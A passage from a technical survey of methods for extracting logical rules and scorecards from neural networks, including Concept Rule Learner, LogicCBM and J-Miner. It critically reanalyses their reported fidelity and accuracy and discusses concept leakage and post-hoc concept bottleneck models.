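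Strict logic is hard to train because a small change in a connection usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore keep a soft copy of each layer, whose connections w can take any value from 0 to 1. For inputs n, its nodes compute

AND node = P(product of all the terms 1 − w·(1 − n))

OR node = 1 − P(product of all the terms 1 − w·n)

with P(x) = 1/(1 − log x)

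An input with w = 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A false input with w = 1 makes the AND product zero, and a false input with w between 0 and 1 lowers the product without making it zero. For example, if crust is present with w = 0.9 and an ulcer is absent with w = 0.2, the factors are 1 and 0.8, and the soft AND is P(0.8), or about 0.82. The strict version rounds the weights to 1 and 0, so it depends only on crust and gives 1.

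The function P keeps long products from vanishing. The skin data has 48 concepts, and 48 factors of 0.5 multiply to about 4 × 10^−15, which leaves almost no gradient. P turns this product into 0.03.

During training, the strict layers make the prediction. Gradient grafting then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that prediction and applies it to the soft layers to update their connections. Rounding the concepts requires a similar approximation, the straight-through estimator, which lets gradients pass through the rounding. A penalty on the size of the connections keeps the rules short.

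#### What the rules decide

In one published example, when a rule combining crust and erythema (reddened skin) is true, it adds 0.828 to the score for "malignant" and subtracts 0.435 from the score for "benign", which moves the gap between them by 1.263 towards "malignant". The individual rules are exact, but the diagnosis is a weighted sum, so other rules can outweigh this one. A doctor who wants to know why a lesion was classified as malignant has to add up the weights of every rule that was true.

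The researchers tested the system on skin lesions, which it sorted into benign and malignant, and on five types of white blood cell. Hard CBM is a concept bottleneck model that also rounds its concepts but has no logical layers:

| Model | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Lesions from an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 76.4% | 98.9% | 62.4% |
| Hard CBM | 73.5% | 98.2% | 63.8% |
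| Concept Rule Learner | 76.0% | 98.7% | 73.5% |

On familiar data, the logical layers recover most of the performance lost to rounding. The researchers call the improvement over hard CBM significant, but for skin lesions it is 2.4 points, and both models' results varied by about 3 points across the five rounds of testing.

On the unseen collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, Concept Rule Learner lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while the other six models lost between 10 and 14. The paper attributes this to rules that hold across hospitals and cameras. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because the full collection has 485 benign images and 171 malignant ones. Answering "benign" every time would be right on 73.9% of them, slightly more than Concept Rule Learner's 73.5%.

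The F1 score is more informative because it penalises a model for missing malignant lesions. A model that always answered "benign" would score about 42%, averaged over the two classes. Concept Rule Learner scored 63.4% and the next-best model 59.7%, a lead of about 4 points instead of 9. Concept Rule Learner's score fell by 12.5 points from the familiar images to the unseen ones, while Hard CBM's fell by 16.5. This suggests that the logical layers helped and that rounding alone doesn't explain the result.

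### LogicCBM and exclusive OR

The arctic fox from the first section, with white fur or brown fur but not both, is an example of exclusive OR, or XOR. In LogicCBM, Vemuri and colleagues compute such relations with soft logic gates, which accept any values between 0 and 1:

| Gate | Formula | a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.98 |
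| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| a IMPLIES b | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The formulas give the ordinary truth tables when a and b are 0 or 1. They are smooth in between, so gradients can pass through them.

A weighted sum with a single cut-off can't express XOR, because if two weights each pass the cut-off alone, they also pass it together. The XOR gate avoids this by subtracting 2ab, which is zero unless both concepts are present.

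LogicCBM has 250 logic neurons for the bird data, and each takes one pair of concepts as input. Two true-or-false inputs can be combined by 16 different gates, including the constants "true" and "false". Each neuron learns 16 gate weights that add up to 1, multiplies every gate's output by its weight, and passes on the largest product. A linear layer then combines the neurons' outputs into class scores.

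Taking the largest product can make a neuron misleading to read. Suppose its weights are 0.5 for XOR, 0.4 for OR and close to zero for the rest. If exactly one concept is true, the XOR product is largest and the neuron outputs 0.5. If both are true, XOR gives 0, so the OR product is largest and the neuron outputs 0.4. The neuron's largest weight is on XOR, but it behaves much more like OR. A neuron matches its label only if one gate has nearly all the weight.

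#### Accuracy on photographs

| Model | CUB (200 birds) | AwA2 (50 animals) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| With an extra hidden layer | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| LogicCBM | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| LogicCBM with 8 gates | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

The hidden layer in the second row can also compute XOR. On CIFAR-100, it gives most of LogicCBM's improvement, so that gain may come from extra flexibility of any kind. It makes the model slightly worse on CUB, where the gates seem to add a benefit beyond extra flexibility.

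LogicCBM's 6-point lead on CUB depends on a fairly weak baseline. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained concept bottleneck classified 80.1% of the bird photographs correctly, only a point below LogicCBM. Koh and colleagues used 112 cleaned-up attributes, while Vemuri and colleagues used all 312, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. On another dataset, with more than 500 kinds of scene, LogicCBM and the ordinary model both reached about 85%.

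Vemuri and colleagues take the drop in performance with only eight gates as evidence that gate variety matters. The eight that remain are AND, OR, the two constants, and each concept on its own or negated. But the reduced model does 12 points worse than an ordinary concept bottleneck, even though it can pass concepts on unchanged. Losing XOR can't explain this gap, because the ordinary model has no XOR gates either. With only 250 neurons for 312 concepts, and one gate for each pair, the logic layer may itself discard information that the other gates help to keep.

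Vemuri and colleagues also tried deeper rules by stacking logic layers, but accuracy on CUB fell to 77.6% with two layers and 58.8% with three. They made the layers narrower as they added them, down to 60 neurons for 200 species in the deepest version, so the loss may be due to width as much as depth.

#### Tests where the right rule is known

Nobody knows the true rule for a bird species, so the researchers built tasks with known rules to test LogicCBM. It learned "c1 XOR c2" on XOR with two inputs and, using two layers, "c1 XOR c2 XOR c3" on a version with three. Deep Concept Reasoner, an earlier method limited to AND, OR and NOT, needed a much longer rule. In disjunctive normal form, an XOR of n inputs takes 2^(n−1) clauses, which is 4 for three inputs and 512 for ten.

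The third task, CLEVR-Logic, uses computer-generated pictures of simple solids. One class might contain pictures with a sphere or a cone but not both. LogicCBM recovered the correct rule for all three classes shown and made no errors, while Deep Concept Reasoner misclassified 0.4–1.7% of the pictures.

These results show that training can find a correct rule when one exists and the gates can express it. The tasks are otherwise very easy. The two XOR models trained on the complete truth table, and the pictures involve four kinds of object, with one short formula defining each class. Bird species have no such formula, and the linear layer combines up to 250 neurons for each species.

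Vemuri and colleagues also compared LogicCBM with the psi network, the sparsely connected design from the previous section. They trained both on the human concept labels for CUB, without images. LogicCBM classified 64% correctly and the psi network 51%. This supports using the gates to get from concepts to classes, but the comparison covers only accuracy, not the quality of the rules.

The 64% also makes the main result harder to interpret, because LogicCBM does 17 points better when it predicts the concepts from photographs than when people supply them. The labels for individual photographs are noisy, and the image network may smooth out some of the errors. But its concept values may also carry information about the species that the labels don't contain (concept leakage). Leakage is plausible because the concept loss had only a hundredth of the weight of the species loss in training. Raising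 that to a tenth cut accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2%, and equal weight cut it to 41.9%.

#### Random pairs work as well as learned ones

LogicCBM can learn which concepts to pair, but random pairs gave equivalent accuracy on all three photograph datasets, so Vemuri and colleagues used random pairs for efficiency. Pairing correlated concepts gave lower accuracy, 80.4% instead of 81.6% on CUB and 65.3% instead of 69.0% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the logic layer has enough redundancy for later training to make use of whichever pairs are chosen.

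The 312 bird concepts form 48,516 possible pairs, and 250 neurons cover about 0.5% of them. In one published rule, the grasshopper sparrow has either grey as its main colour or an olive belly, but not both. Another model with different random pairs would almost certainly lack this rule and be about as accurate. For scenes, the rules include "a beach house has a railing or is a place for reading". These rules describe how one trained network combines the pairs it received, and they are poor evidence of what distinguishes a sparrow or a beach house.

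### The cost of true-or-false concepts

LogicCBM's gates receive graded concept values, so its 81.1% isn't the accuracy of strict logical rules. To measure the effect of strict values, Vemuri and colleagues trained ordinary concept bottlenecks with the concepts rounded to true or false before the linear layer. Hard CBM provides the same comparison for the medical images:

| Task | Classes | Graded concepts | True-or-false concepts | Loss in points |
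|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 75.2% | 63.6% | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 55.4% | 47.4% | 8.0 |
| AwA2 | 50 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 5.8 |
| Blood cells | 5 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 0.7 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | 76.4% | 73.5% | 2.9 |

The loss is larger on tasks with many classes. Similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so the class layer may need the graded values to separate them. Five tasks from two papers are too few to establish a trend, but NeSyFOLD's rules also became less accurate as the number of room types grew.

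Part of the lost accuracy may have come from concept leakage, in which case losing it makes the model's explanations more faithful. But rounding doesn't guarantee this. On the blood cells, hard CBM got only 64.5% of the concepts right, compared with 95.2% for the graded model and 95.3% for Concept Rule Learner, yet it still identified 98.2% of the cells. Its zeros and ones evidently carried information about the cell type that didn't match the concepts they were labeled with, so a rule built on them could be logical and still describe the cells incorrectly.

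## J-Miner: Boolean rules and weighted scorecards for language-model classifiers

J-Miner, a method from August 2026, fits a rule to an existing classifier's predictions and leaves the classifier unchanged, as ERIC does. CHiQPM, Concept Rule Learner and LogicCBM require training a new network. The classifiers J-Miner works on are small language models already specialised for one task, such as spotting spam. The method reads their features out as words, so the features in its rules have names, unlike those in NeuroLogic's rules for a tweet classifier.

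### Reading words from hidden states

The last layer of a language model is itself a classifier, which scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible next word. J-Miner applies that layer's weights to internal states from earlier layers. To make those states comparable with the final one, it uses the Jacobian lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The word scores for a state h in layer ℓ are

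U × Norm(J_ℓ × h)

where U holds the vocabulary weights, Norm is the model's final rescaling step and J_ℓ is a matrix of average effects. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) defines it, J_ℓ records how a small change to a state in layer ℓ alters the final-layer states at the same position and later ones, averaged over many texts. An average can be wrong for a particular text, so the top-scoring words are only an approximate reading of the state.

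Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, estimated these matrices from Wikipedia articles, then turned the word scores into predicates:

1. At every position in the input text, in each of the last ten layers, keep the three highest-scoring words.
2. Discard the names of the classes and words from the surrounding prompt.
3. Count a word as present if it appears in at least one of these lists, and as absent otherwise.
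4. Drop words that are present in fewer than 3% of the texts used to build the rule.
5. For each remaining word, compare how often it is present in texts that the classifier assigns to one class and in texts that it assigns to the other. Keep the 16 words with the largest difference.

The threshold here is a rank, so a word that ranks fourth everywhere counts as absent, however high its score. "NOT nobody" therefore means only that "nobody" never reached the top three, not that the text is about somebody or that the classifier represents the opposite of "nobody".

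With two classes, the absolute difference in step 5 equals NeuroLogic's purity minus 1. If "bad" is present in 60% of the reviews classified as negative and 15% of those classified as positive, the difference is 45 percentage points. The selection does not use the classifier's own weights for the two classes.

### A formula and a scorecard

Gao and colleagues fit two kinds of rule to the classifier's predictions. The first is a Boolean formula with at most five literals, where a literal is a predicate with or without a NOT. For one sentiment classifier, the formula is

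(amazing OR NOT nobody) AND NOT bad AND NOT dead AND NOT worse, so positive

The second is a scorecard, which gives each of the 16 variables a weight, adds up the weights of those present, and predicts the positive class if the sum plus an intercept is above zero. Logistic regression sets the weights, so they are not taken from the network.

In the paper's example, "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are present. The formula gives "negative" because of "bad" and "worse". The scorecard adds 1.093 for "amazing", subtracts 2.093 for "bad" and 1.202 for "worse", and adds the intercept of −0.053. The total is −2.255, so the scorecard also gives "negative".

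The two rules handle conflicting evidence differently. In the formula, "worse" rules out a positive answer whatever else is present. In the scorecard, "amazing" and "worse" together give −0.162, and one more positive variable, such as "happy", could reverse the answer. When none of the variables is present, the formula gives "positive" because all its NOT conditions hold, while the scorecard has only its intercept and gives "negative". This happened on 10 of the 600 sentiment test texts.

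The main results use a separate classifier for each task, all built from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The last column is a baseline scorecard whose 16 variables record whether particular words literally occur in the text:

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity of formula | Fidelity of scorecard | Fidelity of literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
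| Sentiment | 90.5% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.5% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| HateXplain (3 classes) | 62.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| SNIPS-3 (3 classes) | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| SNIPS-7 (7 classes) | 98.2% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 81.7% |

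On the six two-class tasks, the scorecards average 88.8% and the formulas 86.0%, but the scorecards have 16 variables and the formulas at most five literals. Smaller scorecards in the same paper average 85.0% with four variables and 87.1% with eight, so most or all of the gap could be due to size. The gap therefore doesn't show that adding up evidence describes the classifiers better than AND and OR. The comparison with smaller scorecards is also imperfect, because the formula search could choose variables that work well together, while a small scorecard had to take the top-ranked ones.

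With more than two classes, J-Miner fits one formula per class, so it can use up to 35 literals in total on SNIPS-7. The formulas perform as well as the scorecards on SNIPS-7 and slightly better on HateXplain.

### What a few variables recover

A single variable with an intercept reproduces 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average over the two-class tasks. Always giving the classifier's most common answer would match between 50.0% and 57.2%, depending on the task. Single-variable fidelity ranges from 95.0% for spam to 58.3% for sarcasm, where one variable helps very little. For sarcasm, fidelity reached 82.8% with 64 variables and was still rising.

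The literal-word baseline averages 71.7%, 17 points below the J-Miner scorecards. This is good evidence that the rules aren't just matching words. It is weaker evidence against word-based rules in general, because the 3% filter removes most of the informative words. For example, few individual insults occur in 3% of all messages. On the sarcasm data, only 24 words passed the filter, while J-Miner had at least 521 candidates on every task.

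The variables also evidently respond to much more than the words they are named after. When a variable was present, its printed word occurred in the text only about 10% of the time. Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards after removing these literal matches, and average fidelity barely changed, at 88.6%. This doesn't establish that a variable called "worse" responds to the idea of something being worse. In the toxicity scorecard, "absolutely" counts towards "toxic", which is hard to understand from the name alone.

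Another possibility is that the variables repeat a decision the classifier has already made. J-Miner excludes the class name "negative" but allows near-synonyms such as "bad". To test this, the researchers built rules from layer 14 alone. For sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, reading the class directly from that layer, at the position where the classifier gives its answer, matched the final decision on only 55–60% of texts, while the layer-14 rules matched it on 83–89%. The rules therefore use information in the text positions before the decision is readable at the answer position, though the text positions may already hold a partial decision.

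J-Miner also outperformed literal words for larger Qwen models and for classifiers built from Gemma, Llama and Phi, leading in all 24 comparisons by 11.5 to 35.5 points. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to describe. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, fidelity fell from 84.3% to 78.0% on sentiment and rose from 90.5% to 92.0% on toxicity.

#### Classes without a variable

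Choosing the 16 variables from one ranking has a weakness when there are several classes, because the variables with the largest differences may all concern the same few classes. For SNIPS-7, which sorts commands to a voice assistant, two of the seven classes had no variable of their own, and the scorecard found only 16.5% of the inputs that the classifier assigned to one of them. None of the 16 variables was present on 126 of the 665 test inputs. The scorecard gives all of those inputs the same answer, because only the intercepts contribute to their scores.

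HateXplain has the same problem. No selected variable represents its "offensive" class, 134 of 600 inputs have no variable present, and the scorecard is less than a point better than literal words. On the two-class toxicity task, this default applied to 225 of 600 texts. It does less harm there because "not toxic" is a sensible answer when nothing suspicious is found, but the rule then gives no positive reason for its answer.

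### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) trains one together with a classifier, so that the task-relevant features gather in a small part of the list. Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of four tasks. They counted a feature as true if its activation anywhere in the text reached at least half its highest value on the texts used to build the rule. They then selected 16 features and fitted a scorecard as before.

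The autoencoder features gave a mean fidelity of 91.7%, against 89.9% for J-Miner's words. The features did better on three tasks and worse on sentiment. Reading words from the hidden states without the Jacobian correction gave 90.8%, so the correction slightly lowers fidelity, but it makes the variables more readable. Of the 64 variables selected over the four tasks, 63 were complete English words with the correction and only 24 without it. The rest were mostly fragments or text in other scripts.

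Using J-Miner's words instead of autoencoder features reduces fidelity more when formulas are short. Formulas with four literals averaged 91.2% fidelity with autoencoder features and 86.7% with J-Miner's words. However, someone has to work out what each autoencoder feature stands for before reading such a formula. J-Miner provides names, though these still need checking.

### Deleting the words behind a variable

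Fidelity measures only whether the answers match, so the researchers also tested whether the classifier responds to the parts of the text that a rule relies on. For each text, they took the variable with the largest weight among those present and deleted the words at the positions where the lens had read it out. If the variable counted towards "spam", the deletion should make the classifier lean less towards "spam". As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words.

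The classifier moved in the predicted direction in 60.9% of cases on average, compared with 48.5% for random deletions. The advantage was statistically significant on all six tasks, so the positions affect the classifier's output. But the predictions are not reliable for individual texts. On film reviews, they were right only 51.5% of the time, against 39.0% for random deletions. The test also counts any shift in the classifier's leaning, however slight, even if the decision stays the same.

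About 37% of the test texts didn't qualify, for instance because no variable was present or the deletion would have removed at least half the words. Deleting words also changes everything the classifier computes from them, not just the named variable. Altering the variable's direction inside the network, without changing the text, would test more directly whether the classifier uses the variable.

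### Following the classifier into its mistakes

On the two-class tasks, the classifiers are right on 92.0% of texts on average. A rule that always gave the true label would therefore have a fidelity of 92.0%, higher than J-Miner's 88.8%, without containing any information about the classifiers. A rule can have high fidelity to a good classifier simply because both solve the task.

One can estimate how much agreement to expect on these grounds. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses two observers whose mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, they are both right or both wrong on a share of inputs equal to

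p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With two classes, this is also how often they give the same answer. Applying the formula to each J-Miner scorecard and its classifier gives an average of 81.0%, so two reasonably accurate but unrelated classifiers would produce most of the 88.8%.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, examine a measure that corrects for this:

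(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two are always right and wrong together. For the scorecards, it is about 0.63 on toxicity, 0.53 on spam and 0.21 on sarcasm. By this measure, the toxicity rule is more informative about its classifier than the spam rule is, even though its fidelity is lower (90.5% against 98.3%). Klein and colleagues caution that the measure is noisy when mistakes are rare, as they are for spam, and that it can't be high when the two accuracies differ a lot, as they do for sarcasm.

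The paper's hardest test uses only the 281 of 3,300 test texts that the classifiers got wrong. With two classes, a rule can agree with the classifier on these texts only by making the same mistake, so being good at the task doesn't help. The scorecards agreed with the classifiers on 186 of the 281 texts, or 66.2%. The published figures imply that they agreed with about 90% of the classifiers' correct decisions.

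Still, the scorecards repeated 66.2% of the classifiers' mistakes, far more than the 17% or so expected at this accuracy if the mistakes were unrelated. The literal-word rules repeated 50.9%, but they are much less accurate and so make many more mistakes overall.

Shared mistakes can also come from the texts. A sarcastic remark may be ambiguous or mislabeled, and then almost any sensible rule would disagree with its label. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that two models with error rates of 10% and 5% share mistakes on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if they are not. The amount of overlap alone doesn't show whether one model copied the other or the same inputs were hard for both.

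Gao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they kept each scorecard's 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Average fidelity was 88.7%, almost the same as before, and the refitted scorecards repeated 179 of the 281 mistakes, only seven fewer. Fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions added very little, so the weights are a poor guide to how the classifier combines its evidence. They may mostly reflect which variables are useful for the task.

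The variables, however, come from the classifier's internal states, and the researchers chose them using its predictions. If the classifier misreads a friendly joke as an insult, "hate" may be present in its states, and a scorecard will then tend to repeat the mistake whichever labels set its weights. This would explain why the refitted scorecards still followed 63.7% of the mistakes. Ambiguous texts could also explain it, and comparing each scorecard with the predictions of another classifier for the same task would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers already had the classifiers to do this, with six for each of four tasks.

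A rule can match a classifier's outputs closely and still be less accurate than the classifier. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear model to copy a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. J-Miner's scorecards are also less accurate than their classifiers, averaging 86.3% compared with 92.0%.

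#### Higher fidelity from less accurate variables

In the last experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the classifier's internal states with a separate text model of 33 million parameters, trained to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be present. They applied the original scorecard to these predictions. Fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the predictions contained errors. When they also trained the text model to match the classifier's decisions, fidelity rose to 93.3%, even though the model predicted the variables less accurately than before. On sarcasm, fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3%.

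The errors helped because they tended to push the score towards the classifier's answer, an effect similar to concept leakage. A text model of the same size, trained to copy the classifier without any variables or rule, reached 92.8%. The scorecard's words and weights were the same in every version, but in the one with the highest fidelity, "worse" may be marked present partly because the text model predicts that the classifier will answer "negative".

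## Where the methods agree and where their rules depart from the network

The methods in the earlier sections all describe a network's last step with a limited set of features and a simple way of combining them. They differ in how they choose features and thresholds, and in what they compare the finished rule with:

| Method | What selects the features | Where thresholds come from | How features combine | What fidelity compares the rule with |
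|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-of-N, Towell and Shavlik | Groups of similar weights | None (inputs are close to 0 or 1) | Counts, weighted counts, NOT | Network's answer on training examples |
| M-of-N, Odense and d'Avila Garcez | Size of the weights | Most informative cut-off | Counts, NOT | One output unit at a time |
| VisionLogic, first version | Average rank of contributions | Weakest image on which the feature ranks first | AND and OR in the rules, a ranking score in the tests | Network's choice among 1,000 classes |
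| VisionLogic, revised version | Largest contributions, until the prediction returns | Weakest selected case in each class | Sum of contributions | Nothing (it matches by construction) |
| NeuroLogic, current version | Purity | Highest purity | AND, OR, NOT | Network's answer on four small benchmarks |
| NeSyFOLD | A rule learner fitted to the true labels | Mean and spread of filter norms | AND, NOT, an ordered list | Network's answer |
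| Entropy-based network | Size of the weights after sparse training | Fixed at 0.5 | AND, OR, NOT | Network's answer, probably one class at a time |
| CHiQPM | A solver that uses correlations with classes | Mean activation (higher values stay graded) | Sum of five features | Nothing (the sum is the model) |
| Concept Rule Learner | Trained connections | Rounded concept predictions | AND, OR, then a weighted sum | Nothing (the rules are in the model) |
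| LogicCBM | Random pairs of concepts | None | 16 logic gates, then a weighted sum | Nothing (the gates are in the model) |
| J-Miner | Difference in frequency between predicted classes | Top three words at each position | AND, OR, NOT, or a weighted sum | Classifier's answer on test texts |

Seven of the eleven methods add up weighted evidence at some point. Across the results, rules come closest to the network when there are few classes and the features are already nearly true or false, as with NeSyFOLD.

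### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Agreement is much easier to reach on some tasks than on others. A rule that always gives the same answer agrees with the network at most 57% of the time on J-Miner's two-class tasks and about 0.1% of the time on VisionLogic's 1,000 classes. On the 200 bird species, its agreement is 99.5% if fidelity is averaged over species.

One can allow for this by calculating what share of the possible improvement over such a trivial rule a method achieves:

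(fidelity − trivial fidelity) / (1 − trivial fidelity)

The entropy-based network's 99.86% on birds becomes 72%, assuming the figure is an average over species. J-Miner's 88.8% becomes about 75%, and VisionLogic's 62.2% on ResNet-50 stays at 62%. The entropy-based network goes from 11 points ahead of J-Miner to slightly behind it.

The adjusted figures still don't rank the methods fairly. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on training examples, some rule sets leave inputs undecided, and several methods retrain the network to make it easier to describe. A fair ranking would require the same trained network, the same test inputs and one definition of fidelity. Each published comparison covers only a few of these methods.

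### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | Case | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a continuous value | The bird with activations (1.4, 0.2, 0.1), whose first feature counts the same as one at 0.5 | Several thresholds per feature, or training activations towards 0 and 1 |
| Leaving out small contributions | Snow, which is missing from the arctic-fox rule but still affects the network | Longer rules, or removing the feature from the network as well |
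| Ignoring rival classes | Pointed ears, which raise the scores of fox and wolf equally | Ranking features by the difference between two classes' weights |
| Meeting unseen patterns | A new jay that matches none of VisionLogic's recorded patterns | A decision tree or default answer, which then has to guess |
| Shortening the rule | REFNE's limit of three features per rule, which left half of the abalone data uncovered | A higher limit |

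The causes overlap, but one can estimate how much of the loss no rule over the same predicates could recover. To do this, one groups the test inputs by which predicates are true and counts how many inputs in each group receive the network's most common answer for that group. A rule gives the same answer to every input in a group, so it can't match the network on more inputs than that. If the network assigns 90% of one group of 60 inputs to a single class, and 70% of another group of 40 to a single class, the best possible fidelity is 82%. If the actual rule reaches 75%, rounding and missing features account for 18 points of the loss, and the way the rule combines its predicates accounts for the other 7.

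This only works if patterns recur. With VisionLogic's 1,944 predicates, nearly every image may have its own pattern, and the ceiling would then be close to 100% and uninformative.

### Concept leakage: full agreement for the wrong reasons

A rule can also misdescribe the network when one of its features doesn't measure the concept it is named after. Fidelity can't reveal this error, because the rule may still agree with the network on every input.

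Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a task with two yes-or-no concepts, c1 and c2, where the correct class is "c1 OR c2". Suppose a network gives concept 1 these scores:

| True c1 | True c2 | Correct class | Network's score for c1 | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | false |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 | false |
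| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | true |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | true |

Rounding the score for concept 1 gives the correct value in every row. But a last layer that only checks whether the unrounded score exceeds 0.25 gets every class right. If the network also scores concept 2 correctly, a truth table of the rounded concepts gives the rule "c1 OR c2". This rule has 100% fidelity even though the last layer doesn't use c2.

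This is concept leakage, since the score for concept 1 also reveals the class. Leakage makes corrections unsafe too. In the second row, a person might notice that concept 1 is absent and correct its score from 0.4 to 0. The network's answer would then change from "yes" to "no", although concept 2 is present and "yes" was right.

Parisini and colleagues measure the leakage of concept i as

max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y))

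where c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is the network's score for it and y is the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the four rows above are equally common, the true c1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the class, while the network's score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 0.62.

In the researchers' own experiments on this task, a model with moderate concept training had essentially the same concept accuracy as a leak-free one, even though its scores for concept 1 also varied with concept 2 and the class. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, two models had perfect concept and class accuracy to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, and the other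 did 67 points worse.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and the leakage score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but imprecise warning. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, uses the score.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model ECBM had a leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the class from the image and bypasses its concepts.

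*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage more directly by retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the class, so accuracy well above chance must come from something else in the concept layer. In this test and a second one, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a model that gets its concept scores without human labels leaked strongly.

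Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes. The concept training may be too weak, or the graded scores may have room for more information than a yes or no. The last layer may be unable to express the true relation between concepts and classes, or important concepts may be missing from the list. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model does better in training if its score for tumour grade also carries any clue about spread.

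### Concept layers added to an existing network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps an existing network unchanged. It learns a layer that turns the network's features into concept scores, then trains a classifier on those scores. The concept labels come from a separate annotated image dataset or from a model that matches images to text.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether these scores measure the concepts they are named after. They replaced the concept layer with random weights, so that each "concept" was a meaningless mixture of features. With enough mixtures, accuracy on photographs of birds and everyday objects came close to the original network's. Concept layers trained on real concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

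This works because a classifier can undo the mixing. Suppose a network has two features, z1 and z2, and we arbitrarily call their sum "stripes" and their difference (z1 − z2) "redness". Half of "stripes" plus half of "redness" is z1, and half of "stripes" minus half of "redness" is z2, so a classifier on the two scores can do anything that a classifier on the features could. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this also holds for longer lists of features, as long as there are at least as many mixtures as independent directions in which the features vary.

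Their main experiment used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. Because the true concepts and the correct rule from concepts to classes are known, the researchers could compare two classifiers on the same concept scores. One learned from the data, and the other applied the correct rule:

| Source of concept training | Concept accuracy | Accuracy of learned classifier | Accuracy of correct rule |
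|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
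| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the concepts are right. In the last row, the correct rule is barely more accurate than guessing, which would give 3%. The learned classifier must therefore be using the scores in a way their names don't describe. A logical rule fitted to its answers could have high fidelity and still misdescribe what the network recognises.

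Concept accuracy is a poor guide too. In the second row, the correct rule gets 99% of the classes right although concept accuracy is only 70%. Most likely, the scores rank the concepts correctly but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The 85% in the last row looks better than it is because most concepts are absent from any one image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of a shape, a colour and a texture, there are at least ten concepts and each image has three. Marking every concept as absent would then be right at least 70% of the time.

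#### Why random errors do less harm

Adding random noise to the labels hardly mattered, because random errors tend to cancel out during training. Systematic errors don't. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it sees water, the concept layer learns to detect water. More precisely, wrong labels do no harm to a linear concept layer if

average of (label error × activation) = 0

for every concept and every feature, with enough data.

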